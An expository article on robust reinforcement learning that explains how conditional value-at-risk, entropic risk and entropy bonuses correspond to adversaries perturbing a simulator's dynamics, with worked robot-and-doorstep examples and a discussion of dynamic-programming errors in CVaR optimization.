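# Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularized objectives as implicit robustness to model error

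## Model error, adversaries and the cheaper objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Training on a physical machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator, or in a model estimated from recorded data, before deploying it. No simulator matches the world exactly, so an agent that scores well in training can fail in use.

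The direct way to make an agent robust to model error is to train it against an opponent that alters the model to reduce the agent's reward. Methods that need less computation leave the model unchanged and modify the agent's objective, either by penalizing risk or by rewarding randomness in its actions. Convex analysis connects these methods to particular kinds of opponents.

### The model and its errors

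The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

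$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The return is a random variable, since chance enters through the transitions and possibly through the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes its expected value.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-legged robot that learns to walk on carpet and must later walk on ice. The state consists of the robot's joint angles and speeds, the actions are the forces at its joints, and the reward might be the distance it covers. The nominal model is the set of transition probabilities and rewards on which the agent trains, in this case the simulator with carpet friction. Model error is any difference between the nominal model and the deployment environment. The difference in friction between carpet and ice is an error in the dynamics. If the owner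 also cares how much power the robot uses, but the simulated reward ignores power, there is an error in the rewards too.

El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warned that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to transition probabilities, whose estimates are often far from accurate. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) considered such solutions of limited practical use because of this sensitivity. Optimization can make the problem worse. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) describes how a policy trained in a model learned from a fixed dataset drifts towards regions that the data do not cover, where the model predicts better outcomes than the agent would actually get.

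### The robust objective

Suppose the designer can write down a collection of models that contains, or probably contains, the true one. Call it the uncertainty set U. The robust objective is the expected return of a policy under the worst model in U, and the robust problem is to make that worst case as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}[R].$$

Rewards can also vary over the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard reading of this formula as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the model. If the deployment environment lies in U, the resulting policy is guaranteed to earn at least the robust value there on average. If the designer builds U from data by a procedure that captures the true model 95 percent of the time, this guarantee holds at least 95 percent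 of the time. A typical U contains every model whose transition probabilities lie within some distance of the estimates, and that distance is larger where there are fewer observations.

For an arbitrary U, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Grand-Clément's proof uses the problem of deciding whether a set of towns connected by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The towns are the states, and the agent has no choices. It starts in its home town and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the existing roads, but the probabilities of arriving at each town must sum to one, as must the probabilities of leaving it. The adversary does best by keeping the agent away from home for as long as possible. With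 n towns, it can reduce the expected return to 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when a full round trip exists, so a method for computing the worst case would also solve the round-trip problem.

The trouble comes from the constraint on arrivals, which ties the transitions out of one town to the transitions out of all the others. A rectangular uncertainty set has no such ties: the adversary chooses independently at each state, or at each state and action. Iyengar (2005), who attached a separate set of distributions to each state-action pair, stated the condition under the name "rectangularity". With one set U(s, a) for each pair, the problem breaks up into small ones, and the value V(s) of starting in state s satisfies

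$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V(s') \Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most reinforcement learning, with a minimum added. Standard algorithms solve it by repeated substitution, as long as the inner minimum is easy to compute.

If the adversary's choices are independent across states but tied across the actions within a state, the best policy against model error may have to randomize. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the optimal policy takes one of its two actions with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, because if it always took the same action, the adversary could pick a model in which that action does badly.

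Rectangularity makes the adversary less realistic. The whole floor has a single friction coefficient, but a rectangular adversary can choose low friction for one stride and high friction for the next. Rigter points out that the assumption lets every transition take its worst value at once, and that the resulting policies are often too cautious.

### Training against an adversary

A walking robot's states are continuous and far too numerous to compute an exact minimum, so explicit adversarial training replaces the minimum with a second learner. Pinto and colleagues treated modeling errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push at the foot against the direction of motion. Their adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns where and when to push. Training alternates, with one policy held fixed while the other improves. Other designs let the adversary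 disturb the agent's actions or alter the dynamics directly. These methods need a second policy network and often more. The method that Lee and Lee (2026) propose in *Taming the Adversary* also has a second critic, a network that estimates long-run totals, to track how hard the adversary is pushing. Training can also be unstable. Pinto and colleagues found better average rewards than their baseline on four simulated locomotion tasks, over 50 training runs each, but warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Nine years later, Lee and Lee still describe direct adversarial training as often unstable, since the adversary can learn faster than the agent, and they note that earlier remedies added tuning and overhead. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, similarly criticize the additional components and hyperparameters. Both papers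 propose alternatives, so their criticisms should be discounted somewhat, though Pinto and colleagues also warned of instability in their own method.

### Three objectives without an adversary

A surrogate objective replaces the robust objective and needs no adversary during training. Two of the three surrogates relevant here are risk measures, which turn a random return into a single score. For example, suppose that in the simulator the robot crosses the room with probability 0.9, for a return of 10, and falls with probability 0.1, for a return of 0. The expected return is 9.

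Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst α fraction of cases. If q_u(R) is the u-quantile of the return, the value that the return stays at or below with probability u, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(R)\, du.$$

At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the robot's runs is half falls and half successful crossings, so the CVaR is 5. CVaR equals the expected return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α shrinks to zero.

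Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility: the sure amount that an agent with that utility would accept in exchange for the gamble. For a cost Z it is (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)]. A return is a negative cost, and the corresponding score is

$$\rho_\theta(R) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta R}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, which increases with θ. For small θ, the score is close to the expected return minus θ/2 times the variance. With θ = 0.1, the robot's score is 8.41. Much of the literature on risk uses costs instead of returns, so the bad tail is the upper one and the signs flip.

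The remaining surrogate, the entropy bonus, leaves the return alone and looks at the policy. Entropy measures how random a distribution is. For the action probabilities in state s it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s),$$

which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches log n when it picks uniformly among n actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes

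$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \tau\, H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the temperature τ sets the weight of the bonus. The intuition is that an agent with several ways of doing a task has something left when one of them fails. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in its path. The policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got round the obstacle, whereas the ordinary policy almost always ran into it.

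A close relative of entropy appears throughout the theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two agree and infinite when q allows something that p rules out. It is not symmetric, so the order of q and p matters. The entropy of a policy over n actions equals log n minus the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy. An entropy bonus is therefore, up to a constant, a penalty for diverging from the uniform policy, and a designer can replace the uniform policy with any other reference policy.

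### Chance and ignorance

CVaR and entropic risk are computed from the nominal model alone. They treat that model as correct and account for the randomness of outcomes within it, while the robust objective accounts for doubt about the model itself. Rigter uses the customary names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent variability, which no amount of data removes, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which data can reduce. For example, a designer may know exactly how often gusts of wind will hit a robot and still not know when the next one will come, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether the floor is ice is epistemic uncertainty, because the question has a fixed answer that the designer lacks.

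An objective can protect against model error without protecting against bad luck, and the reverse is also possible. The robust objective takes an expected value within each model, so it ignores how much returns vary by chance. Rigter considers this reasonable when the policy will run many times and good and bad runs average out. In a simulator with no randomness, a deterministic policy has only one possible return, and its CVaR and entropic risk equal that return at any CVaR level or entropic risk parameter. Training on either measure there therefore gives an agent no protection against ice that the simulator leaves out.

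A risk measure can account for model error if the designer assigns probabilities to the models and applies the measure to returns across all of them. Pinto and colleagues motivated their adversary this way, as a means of finding the worst few percent of returns when the physics varies. But the designer then needs a probability for conditions such as ice, and designers usually choose a robust objective because they lack such probabilities. Most uses of risk-sensitive and entropy-regularized objectives train the agent on a single nominal model, so any protection against ignorance of the true model must come from somewhere else.

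### The adversary inside a risk measure

It comes from convex duality. Let ρ(R) be the score that a risk measure gives to a random return R. Grand-Clément calls the measure concave if it has three properties. A return that is at least as high in every outcome never scores lower (monotonicity). Adding a sure amount c to the return adds c to the score (translation invariance). And a blend of two returns scores at least as well as the same blend of their scores, so that hedging never hurts. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, every concave risk measure has a dual representation, a rewriting as a worst case over alternative probabilities:

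$$\rho(R) = \min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + c(Q)\big\}.$$

Here Q ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes, and the penalty c(Q) depends only on Q and may be infinite. The score is what the agent can expect after an adversary replaces the nominal probabilities with a distribution Q of its choice, subject to the penalty c(Q).

The reason is the shape of the score, which forms a surface above the space of possible returns, with one axis for each outcome. Because the surface is concave, its height at any point is that of the lowest plane among those that touch it from above. Each plane's height is a weighted sum of the returns in the different outcomes, plus a constant. The weights add up to one because the score is translation invariant, and none are negative because it is monotone. They therefore form a probability distribution, Q, and the constant is c(Q).

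For the robot, entropic risk with θ = 0.1 corresponds to an adversary that raises the chance of a fall from 10 to about 23 percent. This lowers the expected return to 7.68. The penalty for changing the probabilities is the KL divergence between the new and old ones, divided by θ, which is 0.73. Adding it to the expected return gives 8.41, the same value as the direct formula.

Some risk measures also scale with the return, so that doubling every outcome doubles the score. These are the coherent measures, and CVaR is one of them. For a coherent measure the penalty can only be zero or infinite, which leaves the adversary free inside some set 𝒬 and powerless outside it:

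$$\rho(R) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[R].$$

This has the same form as the inner minimum of the robust objective. The robot's CVaR of 5 is its expected return if the chance of a fall rises to one half, the highest probability that the set for α = 0.2 allows.

Some risk penalties are not equivalent to a worst case over alternative models. Expected return minus variance, for example, scores a sure return of 0 at 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10 at 5 − 25 = −20, even though the gamble never returns less. This objective is therefore not monotone, so no worst case over alternative probabilities, with a penalty attached to each alternative, can reproduce it.

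The dual representation is not directly a robust Markov decision process, because its adversary reweights whole trajectories when the risk measure applies to the total return, whereas model error is in the transition probabilities at each step. Grand-Clément shows that one can translate between the two, but the translated uncertainty set is generally not rectangular, and its transition probabilities may depend on the entire history so far.

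The entropy bonus needs a separate argument because it is a function of the policy's action probabilities. Duality still applies, but the expected return pairs action probabilities with rewards, so the resulting adversary changes the rewards, and extending the argument to changed dynamics takes further steps. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, place these objectives in one family of recursions. The family has one setting for how the agent aggregates over actions, which the entropy bonus changes, and another for how it aggregates over next states, which entropic risk changes. At the pessimistic extreme of the next-state setting, the agent considers only the worst next state that the nominal model allows. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that robust problems with other uncertainty sets require a broader notion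 of uncertainty.

An adversary that can only reweight outcomes the simulator already produces may make falls more frequent, but it cannot produce a slip on ice if the simulated foot never slips. Using CVaR, entropic risk or an entropy bonus for robustness therefore requires establishing which adversary the objective corresponds to and whether that adversary is the one that matters where the agent will be deployed.

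## Conditional value-at-risk as a worst case over reweighted dynamics

Applying CVaR at level α to a policy's total return corresponds to an adversary that can multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to 1/α. By the chain rule of probability, these multipliers change the transition probabilities, so CVaR is a robust objective with an unusual uncertainty set. The papers that establish this link use a total cost Z, so the bad cases are the high-cost ones and the adversary tries to raise the expected cost.

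### Weights on trajectories

Give every trajectory ω a weight ξ(ω), and let the adversary replace its nominal probability P₀(ω) with ξ(ω)P₀(ω). The new probabilities are valid if no weight is negative and the weights average to one under the nominal model. CVaR adds a ceiling of 1/α on every weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1\Big\}.$$

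The adversary maximizes expected cost by giving the full weight 1/α to the highest-cost trajectories first. Once these make up a fraction α of the nominal probability, their new probabilities add up to one, so all other trajectories get probability zero. The expected cost is then the average cost over the worst α fraction, which is the definition of CVaR.

To see that no other choice of weights does better, take any number w. Because the weights average to one,

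$$\mathbb{E}[\xi Z] = w + \mathbb{E}[\xi (Z - w)] \le w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big],$$

where (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds w, or zero if it does not. The inequality holds because the right-hand side ignores the cases cheaper than w and gives all the others the maximum weight. If w is the cost at which the most expensive α fraction begins, the right-hand side equals CVaR, so CVaR is an upper limit for every admissible set of weights.

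The ceiling limits increases in probability much more than decreases. At α = 0.1 the adversary can make a trajectory at most ten times as likely, but it can rule out any event whose nominal probability is 0.9 or less.

### From weights to transition probabilities

The weights now have to become changes to transition probabilities. Fix a deterministic policy, and write hₜ for the history of states up to time t. Adding up the altered probabilities of all trajectories that begin with hₜ gives the altered probability P′(hₜ) of that history. Grand-Clément then defines the altered transition probabilities by division:

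$$P'(s_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \frac{P'(h_{t+1})}{P'(h_t)}.$$

In the product of these fractions along a trajectory, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and what remains is P′(ω), the altered probability of the whole trajectory. Dividing by the nominal probability gives back the weight:

$$\prod_{t} \frac{P'(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} = \xi(\omega) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Conversely, altered transition probabilities define an admissible set of weights if their ratios to the nominal probabilities multiply to at most 1/α along every trajectory.

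Proposition 1 of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) states this result in terms of an error budget η = 1/α. CVaR at level α equals the worst expected cost over all altered dynamics for which the product of the probability ratios along any trajectory is at most η. The adversary can use the budget on one large change or divide it among several smaller ones. With η = 1 it can change nothing, and CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) proves a version that also covers discounted infinite-horizon costs.

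The derivation above and Feinberg and Ding's theorem both apply only to deterministic policies. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent tosses a coin to choose between a route that costs 0 and one that costs 10. Its CVaR at level 0.5 is 10, since half of the runs take the expensive route. An adversary that controls only the transitions cannot influence the coin, so the worst expected cost is 5. For a randomized policy, CVaR is therefore only an upper bound on the worst case over altered dynamics, and the difference comes partly from the agent's own randomization. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not change the best achievable CVaR, because Feinberg and Ding show that some deterministic policy attains it when there are finitely many states and actions. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average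 of the CVaRs of its parts.

### A robot and two doorsteps

Suppose a robot has to cross two doorsteps. At each one it falls with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and a fall costs 10. After a fall it gets up and carries on, so its state at the second doorstep is the same whether or not it fell at the first. The expected total cost is 2.

Two falls happen with probability 0.01 and exactly one fall with probability 0.18. The most expensive tenth of the runs therefore contains every run with two falls and half of those with one, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 11. One set of weights that produces this value is:

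| First doorstep | Second doorstep | Cost | Nominal probability | Weight | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fall | fall | 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| fall | no fall | 10 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| no fall | fall | 10 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| no fall | no fall | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

In the altered dynamics, the robot falls at the first doorstep with probability 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. If it falls there, it falls again at the second doorstep with probability 0.10/0.55, about 0.18. If it does not, it is certain to fall at the second.

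These numbers follow from the budget of 10. Raising the probability of a first fall from 0.1 to 0.55 uses a factor of 5.5, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the second doorstep and caps the probability of another fall at 0.18. If the robot does not fall at the first doorstep, the remaining budget grows to 10/0.5 = 20, because the adversary halved the probability of that outcome from 0.9 to 0.45. Making a fall certain at the second doorstep requires a factor of only 10.

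The worst case is not unique. The adversary could also make either fall certain and leave the other's probability at 0.1. Both choices give an expected cost of 11, and neither requires the adversary to know at the second doorstep what happened at the first.

At level 0.5, the adversary must know whether the robot fell at the first doorstep to reach the CVaR. The budget is 2 and the CVaR is 4, and the only weights that reach 4 double the probability of every trajectory with a fall. With these weights, the probability of a fall at the first doorstep is 0.2. At the second, it is 0.1 if the robot fell at the first and 0.225 if it did not. An adversary that must use the same probability at the second doorstep in both cases can raise the expected cost only to 3, for example by choosing 0.2 at the first doorstep and 0.1 at the second.

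For Proposition 1, Chow and colleagues write each ratio as a function of only the current and next states, but in the proof they replace the product of the ratios with an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory. That step is valid if the ratios may depend on the history, or if the state already records the relevant part of it. In the robot's case, the state at the second doorstep does not record the first fall, so the equality fails unless the ratios can depend on the history. Grand-Clément allows the adversary to use the history, as do Feinberg and Ding.

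The adversary may also need to know what the agent will do later. Feinberg and Ding connect this to the time inconsistency of static CVaR, meaning that the plan with the lowest CVaR at the outset can stop being the best partway through. It is also one reason finding a policy with the lowest static CVaR is hard.

### Nested CVaR and the rectangular adversary

Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total cost. Nested CVaR applies it at every step, working backward from the last. At the second doorstep, the robot's cost is 10 with probability 0.1, so the CVaR of that cost at level 0.1 is 10. At the first doorstep, this 10 counts as a certain future cost and is added to the first doorstep's own CVaR, which is also 10. Nested CVaR is therefore 20, the cost if the robot were certain to fall at both doorsteps.

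The adversary behind this number gets a fresh budget at every step. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, shows that minimizing nested CVaR is equivalent to solving a robust problem with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action:

$$U(s,a) = \Big\{ q \;:\; 0 \le q(s') \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,P_0(s' \mid s,a),\ \sum_{s'} q(s') = 1 \Big\}.$$

This uncertainty set is rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies, with a maximum over q instead of a minimum because the values V are now costs. By the dual form, that maximum is the CVaR of V at the next state. The robust problem and the nested risk problem therefore have the same Bellman equation, and the same action is optimal in each state. Osogami proves this for finite horizons. If the immediate costs are also random, he lets the adversary reweight their distribution under the same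 ceiling, and the equivalent risk objective applies CVaR to each immediate cost as well.

Over T steps, the nested adversary can multiply a trajectory's probability by up to (1/α)ᵀ. For the two doorsteps this factor is 100, just enough to raise the probability of two falls from 1 percent to 100 percent. With ten doorsteps, the expected cost is 10 and static CVaR at level 0.1 is about 28.5, but nested CVaR is 100 because its adversary makes the robot fall at every doorstep. The nominal model gives that outcome a probability of one in ten billion. Chow and colleagues call the nested measure very conservative and present their budgeted adversary as a milder alternative.

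Nested CVaR can also be smaller than static CVaR. Suppose that with probability 0.9 a robot takes a path on which it loses 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and that with probability 0.1 it takes a path on which it always loses 6. At level 0.1, static CVaR is 7.8 and nested CVaR is 6. The static adversary first reduces the probability of the first path from 0.9 to 0.45. It can then multiply the probability of the loss of 10 on that path by 20, which makes the loss certain. The nested adversary can multiply that probability by at most 10, regardless of how it reweighted the earlier step.

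Osogami also addresses the severity of the rectangular set. When α is small, the worst case assigns zero probability to favourable outcomes, and when α is close to one, the set may be too small to include serious errors. He replaces the single ceiling with a concave function of the worst outcomes' total nominal probability, which limits their total altered probability. The matching risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, the robot's designer could give equal weight to the expected cost and to CVaR at level 0.1. The adversary's fall probability would then be 0.55 at each doorstep, and the nested cost of two doorsteps would be 11, the same as static CVaR. But the nested cost still grows in proportion to the number of doorsteps, reaching 55 for ten.

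### Errors that last

In most simulators the typical error is a wrong constant, such as floor friction, which affects every step of every run. A budget for the whole trajectory handles such errors badly. Suppose the doorsteps are icier than in the simulator, and the robot falls at each with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. Two falls in a row are then nine times as likely as in the simulator, which is within the budget of 10, but ten in a row are about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as likely, which is far outside it.

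| | Two doorsteps | Ten doorsteps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, fall probability 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected cost, fall probability 0.3 | 6 | 30 |
| Static CVaR at level 0.1 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Nested CVaR at level 0.1 | 20 | 100 |

With ten doorsteps, the expected cost on ice exceeds the static CVaR that was meant to bound it. The largest constant fall probability that a budget of 10 covers over ten doorsteps is about 0.126. Covering 0.3 requires an α of about 1/59,000, which raises static CVaR to about 66, more than twice the expected cost on ice. Nested CVaR at level 0.1 covers the icy doorsteps, but it also covers a fall probability of 1 at every doorstep, so neither set closely matches the error.

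In NIPS's published reviews of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, by Chow and colleagues, one reviewer raised a related doubt. The reviewer found the limit on the product of errors unintuitive and asked whether it had a realistic interpretation or only made the mathematics easier. Chow and colleagues compared it to an earlier model in which errors occur randomly and independently at each step, so that standard probability bounds limit the number of errors along a trajectory, or the sum of their sizes. They conceded that relating their own limit to a statistical model of parameter uncertainty needed further work.

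The CVaR budget is only partly like a count of errors. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary may depart from the nominal dynamics at most k times along a trajectory. Each departure counts as one, however large it is, and the count never goes down. The CVaR budget depends on the size of each change, and it grows whenever an outcome occurs that the adversary had made less likely. It is hard to think of a physical error that grows in this way, since a floor, for example, does not become more slippery because a robot has just crossed part of it safely.

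The reviewer also worried that a ceiling on increases would not prevent harmful decreases, such as the removal of good transitions. The authors replied that the ceiling also implies a lower limit, because the probabilities must add up to one. That is true when η is close to one, but at η = 10 the lower limit is zero for any outcome with a nominal probability of 0.9 or less. In the robot example above, the worst case gives zero probability to the run without falls, although it is the most likely run in the nominal model.

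### What the nominal model rules out

Reweighting cannot make an impossible trajectory possible, because each weight is a ratio to the nominal probability and is undefined when that probability is zero. Feinberg and Ding, Osogami, and Grand-Clément all restrict the adversary to transitions with positive nominal probability. CVaR and nested CVaR therefore give no protection when the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, because the single trajectory must have a weight of one.

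Rare transitions are only a little better covered. If the simulator makes the robot slip once in a thousand steps, an adversary with a budget of 10 can raise this to once in a hundred. If the real robot slips on three steps out of ten, the budget must be at least 300 to cover the error at even one step.

Errors in the rewards are outside the set as well. The NIPS reviewer asked why the adversary changes only the transition probabilities, and whether the result would also hold for changes to the rewards. Osogami's extension to random costs partly answers this, because his adversary can shift probability among the costs that are possible under the nominal model. Reweighting cannot correct for a missing cost, for example if the simulation leaves out the robot's power consumption.

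The adversary's options also depend on the policy. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the limit applies along the trajectories of the policy under evaluation, so each policy has its own uncertainty set. Imposing the limit along every possible sequence of states and actions gives a single set for all policies, without changing the worst case for any deterministic policy. But that set contains environments whose dynamics can depend on everything the agent has done so far, unlike a fixed list of wrong models such as the same floor with ten different friction values.

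This dependence can make training favor the part of the model that the designer knows least about. Suppose a robot can reach its goal across a yard, where the simulator includes random gusts of wind, or along a corridor, which the simulator treats as deterministic. CVaR adds a penalty to the yard but not to the corridor, even if the gust probabilities come from years of weather records and nobody has measured the corridor floor. Minimizing CVaR can therefore send the robot along the corridor.

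In practice, CVaR sometimes helps against errors that the theorem does not cover. Chow and colleagues tested it on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where a vehicle had to reach a destination. Each move had a cost of 1, and in 5 percent of moves the vehicle went to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle had a cost of 40 and ended the run. They used the nominal map to compute one policy for CVaR at level 0.11 and another for expected cost. They then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs over 20 altered maps, the policy for expected cost failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. The average cost of successful runs was slightly higher with the CVaR policy, at 18.9 compared with 18.1.

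A shifted obstacle turns a safe move into a crash, and in most places that crash has zero probability under the nominal map, so Proposition 1 cannot explain most of the improvement. The improvement probably came from a resemblance between the simulated noise and the actual error. Random moves make it risky to pass close to an obstacle, which would lead the CVaR policy to keep its distance, and that distance also helps when the obstacle is one cell away from where the map puts it.

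### Putting the models inside the risk measure

The usual reply to these objections is to apply CVaR to a distribution over models. In their answer to the reviewers, Chow and colleagues mentioned a distribution over parameter values as an alternative to errors chosen by an adversary. Rigter develops this approach in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, where the state includes the agent's beliefs about which model is true, and the agent updates these beliefs as it acts. Applying CVaR to the total return here penalizes both randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the model.

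In the dual form, a model is drawn from the designer's prior distribution, then a trajectory from that model, and the adversary can multiply the probability of each model-trajectory pair by up to 1/α. This handles persistent errors because the adversary needs to change the probability of an icy floor only once, however many steps the robot takes on it. If the prior gives ice a probability of 0.1, a budget of 1/α = 10 lets the adversary make ice certain. For a deterministic policy, CVaR at level 0.1 is then an upper bound on the expected cost on ice, regardless of the number of doorsteps. With only the nominal model, ten doorsteps required a budget of about 59,000.

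Deterministic simulators are no longer a problem either. If the models in the distribution are all deterministic but differ in friction, the total cost still varies between them, and CVaR responds to that variation.

A designer who cares only about model error can average the cost within each model and then apply CVaR across the models. With ten equally likely models and α = 0.1, the adversary can put all the probability on the model with the highest expected cost, so CVaR equals the worst expected cost over the ten. This is the robust objective whose uncertainty set contains exactly those ten models, with friction held constant throughout each run. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two highest expected costs, which is less sensitive to a single implausible model.

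The designer still has to supply the prior probabilities, and the adversary can now multiply each of them by at most 1/α. When α = 0.1, a prior probability of 0.001 for ice can rise to at most 0.01. If every model in the distribution has carpet on the floor, the adversary still cannot produce ice.

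## Computing a policy that is optimal for conditional value-at-risk

The static CVaR of a given policy is easy to estimate by running the policy many times in the simulator and averaging the worst α fraction of the results. Finding the policy with the best static CVaR is much harder, because the ordinary Bellman equation gives each state one value regardless of what happened earlier, while the effect of a future loss on static CVaR depends on the past. For example, each further fall adds to the CVaR if a robot's losses already place the run among the worst α fraction, but one fall may not affect it if the robot's losses so far are low. An algorithm must therefore track a summary of the past along with the state, which can be either the adversary's remaining budget or the total loss so far.

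### The risk level as part of the state

Chow and colleagues used the adversary's budget, building on a theorem by Pflug and Pichler that splits the CVaR of a fixed policy into CVaRs at the possible next states, each with its own level. If the current level is y, the adversary can multiply the probability of each next state s′ by a weight ξ(s′) of at most 1/y. After a move to s′, the level becomes yξ(s′), so the adversary can multiply the probability of any continuation of the run by at most 1/(yξ(s′)).

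In the two-doorstep example at level 0.1, a weight of 5.5 on a first fall raises the level to 0.55, and a weight of 0.5 on no fall lowers it to 0.05. The CVaR of the second doorstep's cost is 1.82 at level 0.55 and 10 at level 0.05. The expected cost under these weights is 0.55 × (10 + 1.82) + 0.45 × 10 = 11, which is the static CVaR of the whole run.

To choose a policy as well as evaluate one, Chow and colleagues added a minimum over actions:

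$$V(s,y) = \min_{a}\Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\, V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and the weights ξ lie between 0 and 1/y and average to one under the nominal model. The level y starts at α. The agent updates it after each move and looks up the action for the current pair (s, y).

Because y can be any number between 0 and 1, no computer can store V for every pair. Chow and colleagues computed it at a few levels per state and joined the values of yV(s, y) with straight lines. This product is concave in y, so each inner maximum becomes a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The obstacle map described earlier has 3,312 states, so with 21 levels they had to update about 70,000 pairs repeatedly, which took about two hours. They expected a single computation to give the optimal policy for every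 starting state and level.

The inner maximum reintroduces the adversary that a surrogate objective is meant to avoid. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) presents the same equation as a game in which the agent picks an action and the adversary then picks the weights.

### Who chooses first

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this equation can give a wrong answer however closely spaced the levels are. Pflug and Pichler's theorem is exact for a fixed policy, where the adversary chooses its weights knowing what the agent will do. In the equation above, the action at s′ depends on the level there, and the level depends on the weight that the adversary has just given to s′. The agent therefore responds to the adversary's choice.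 If f(π, ξ) is the expected return under policy π and weights ξ, the equation replaces the left-hand side of

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi} f(\pi,\xi) \;\le\; \min_{\xi}\max_{\pi} f(\pi,\xi)$$

with the right-hand side, and the two need not be equal. A rectangular uncertainty set avoids the problem because the adversary has the same options at s′ whatever it did before, so the best action there does not depend on its earlier choices.

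In Hau and colleagues' counterexample, a run starts in state A or state B, each with probability 0.5. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The adversary tries to lower the expected return. The conditional value-at-risk level is 0.5.

With the safe action, half of all runs return 0 and the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half includes all the runs that return −50 and some that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Randomizing between the two does not help, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

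The adversary can at most double the probability of any outcome, which lets it give state A any probability from 0 to 1. Whatever budget remains, it uses to make the gamble's loss more likely. The expected returns are then:

| Probability of A | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

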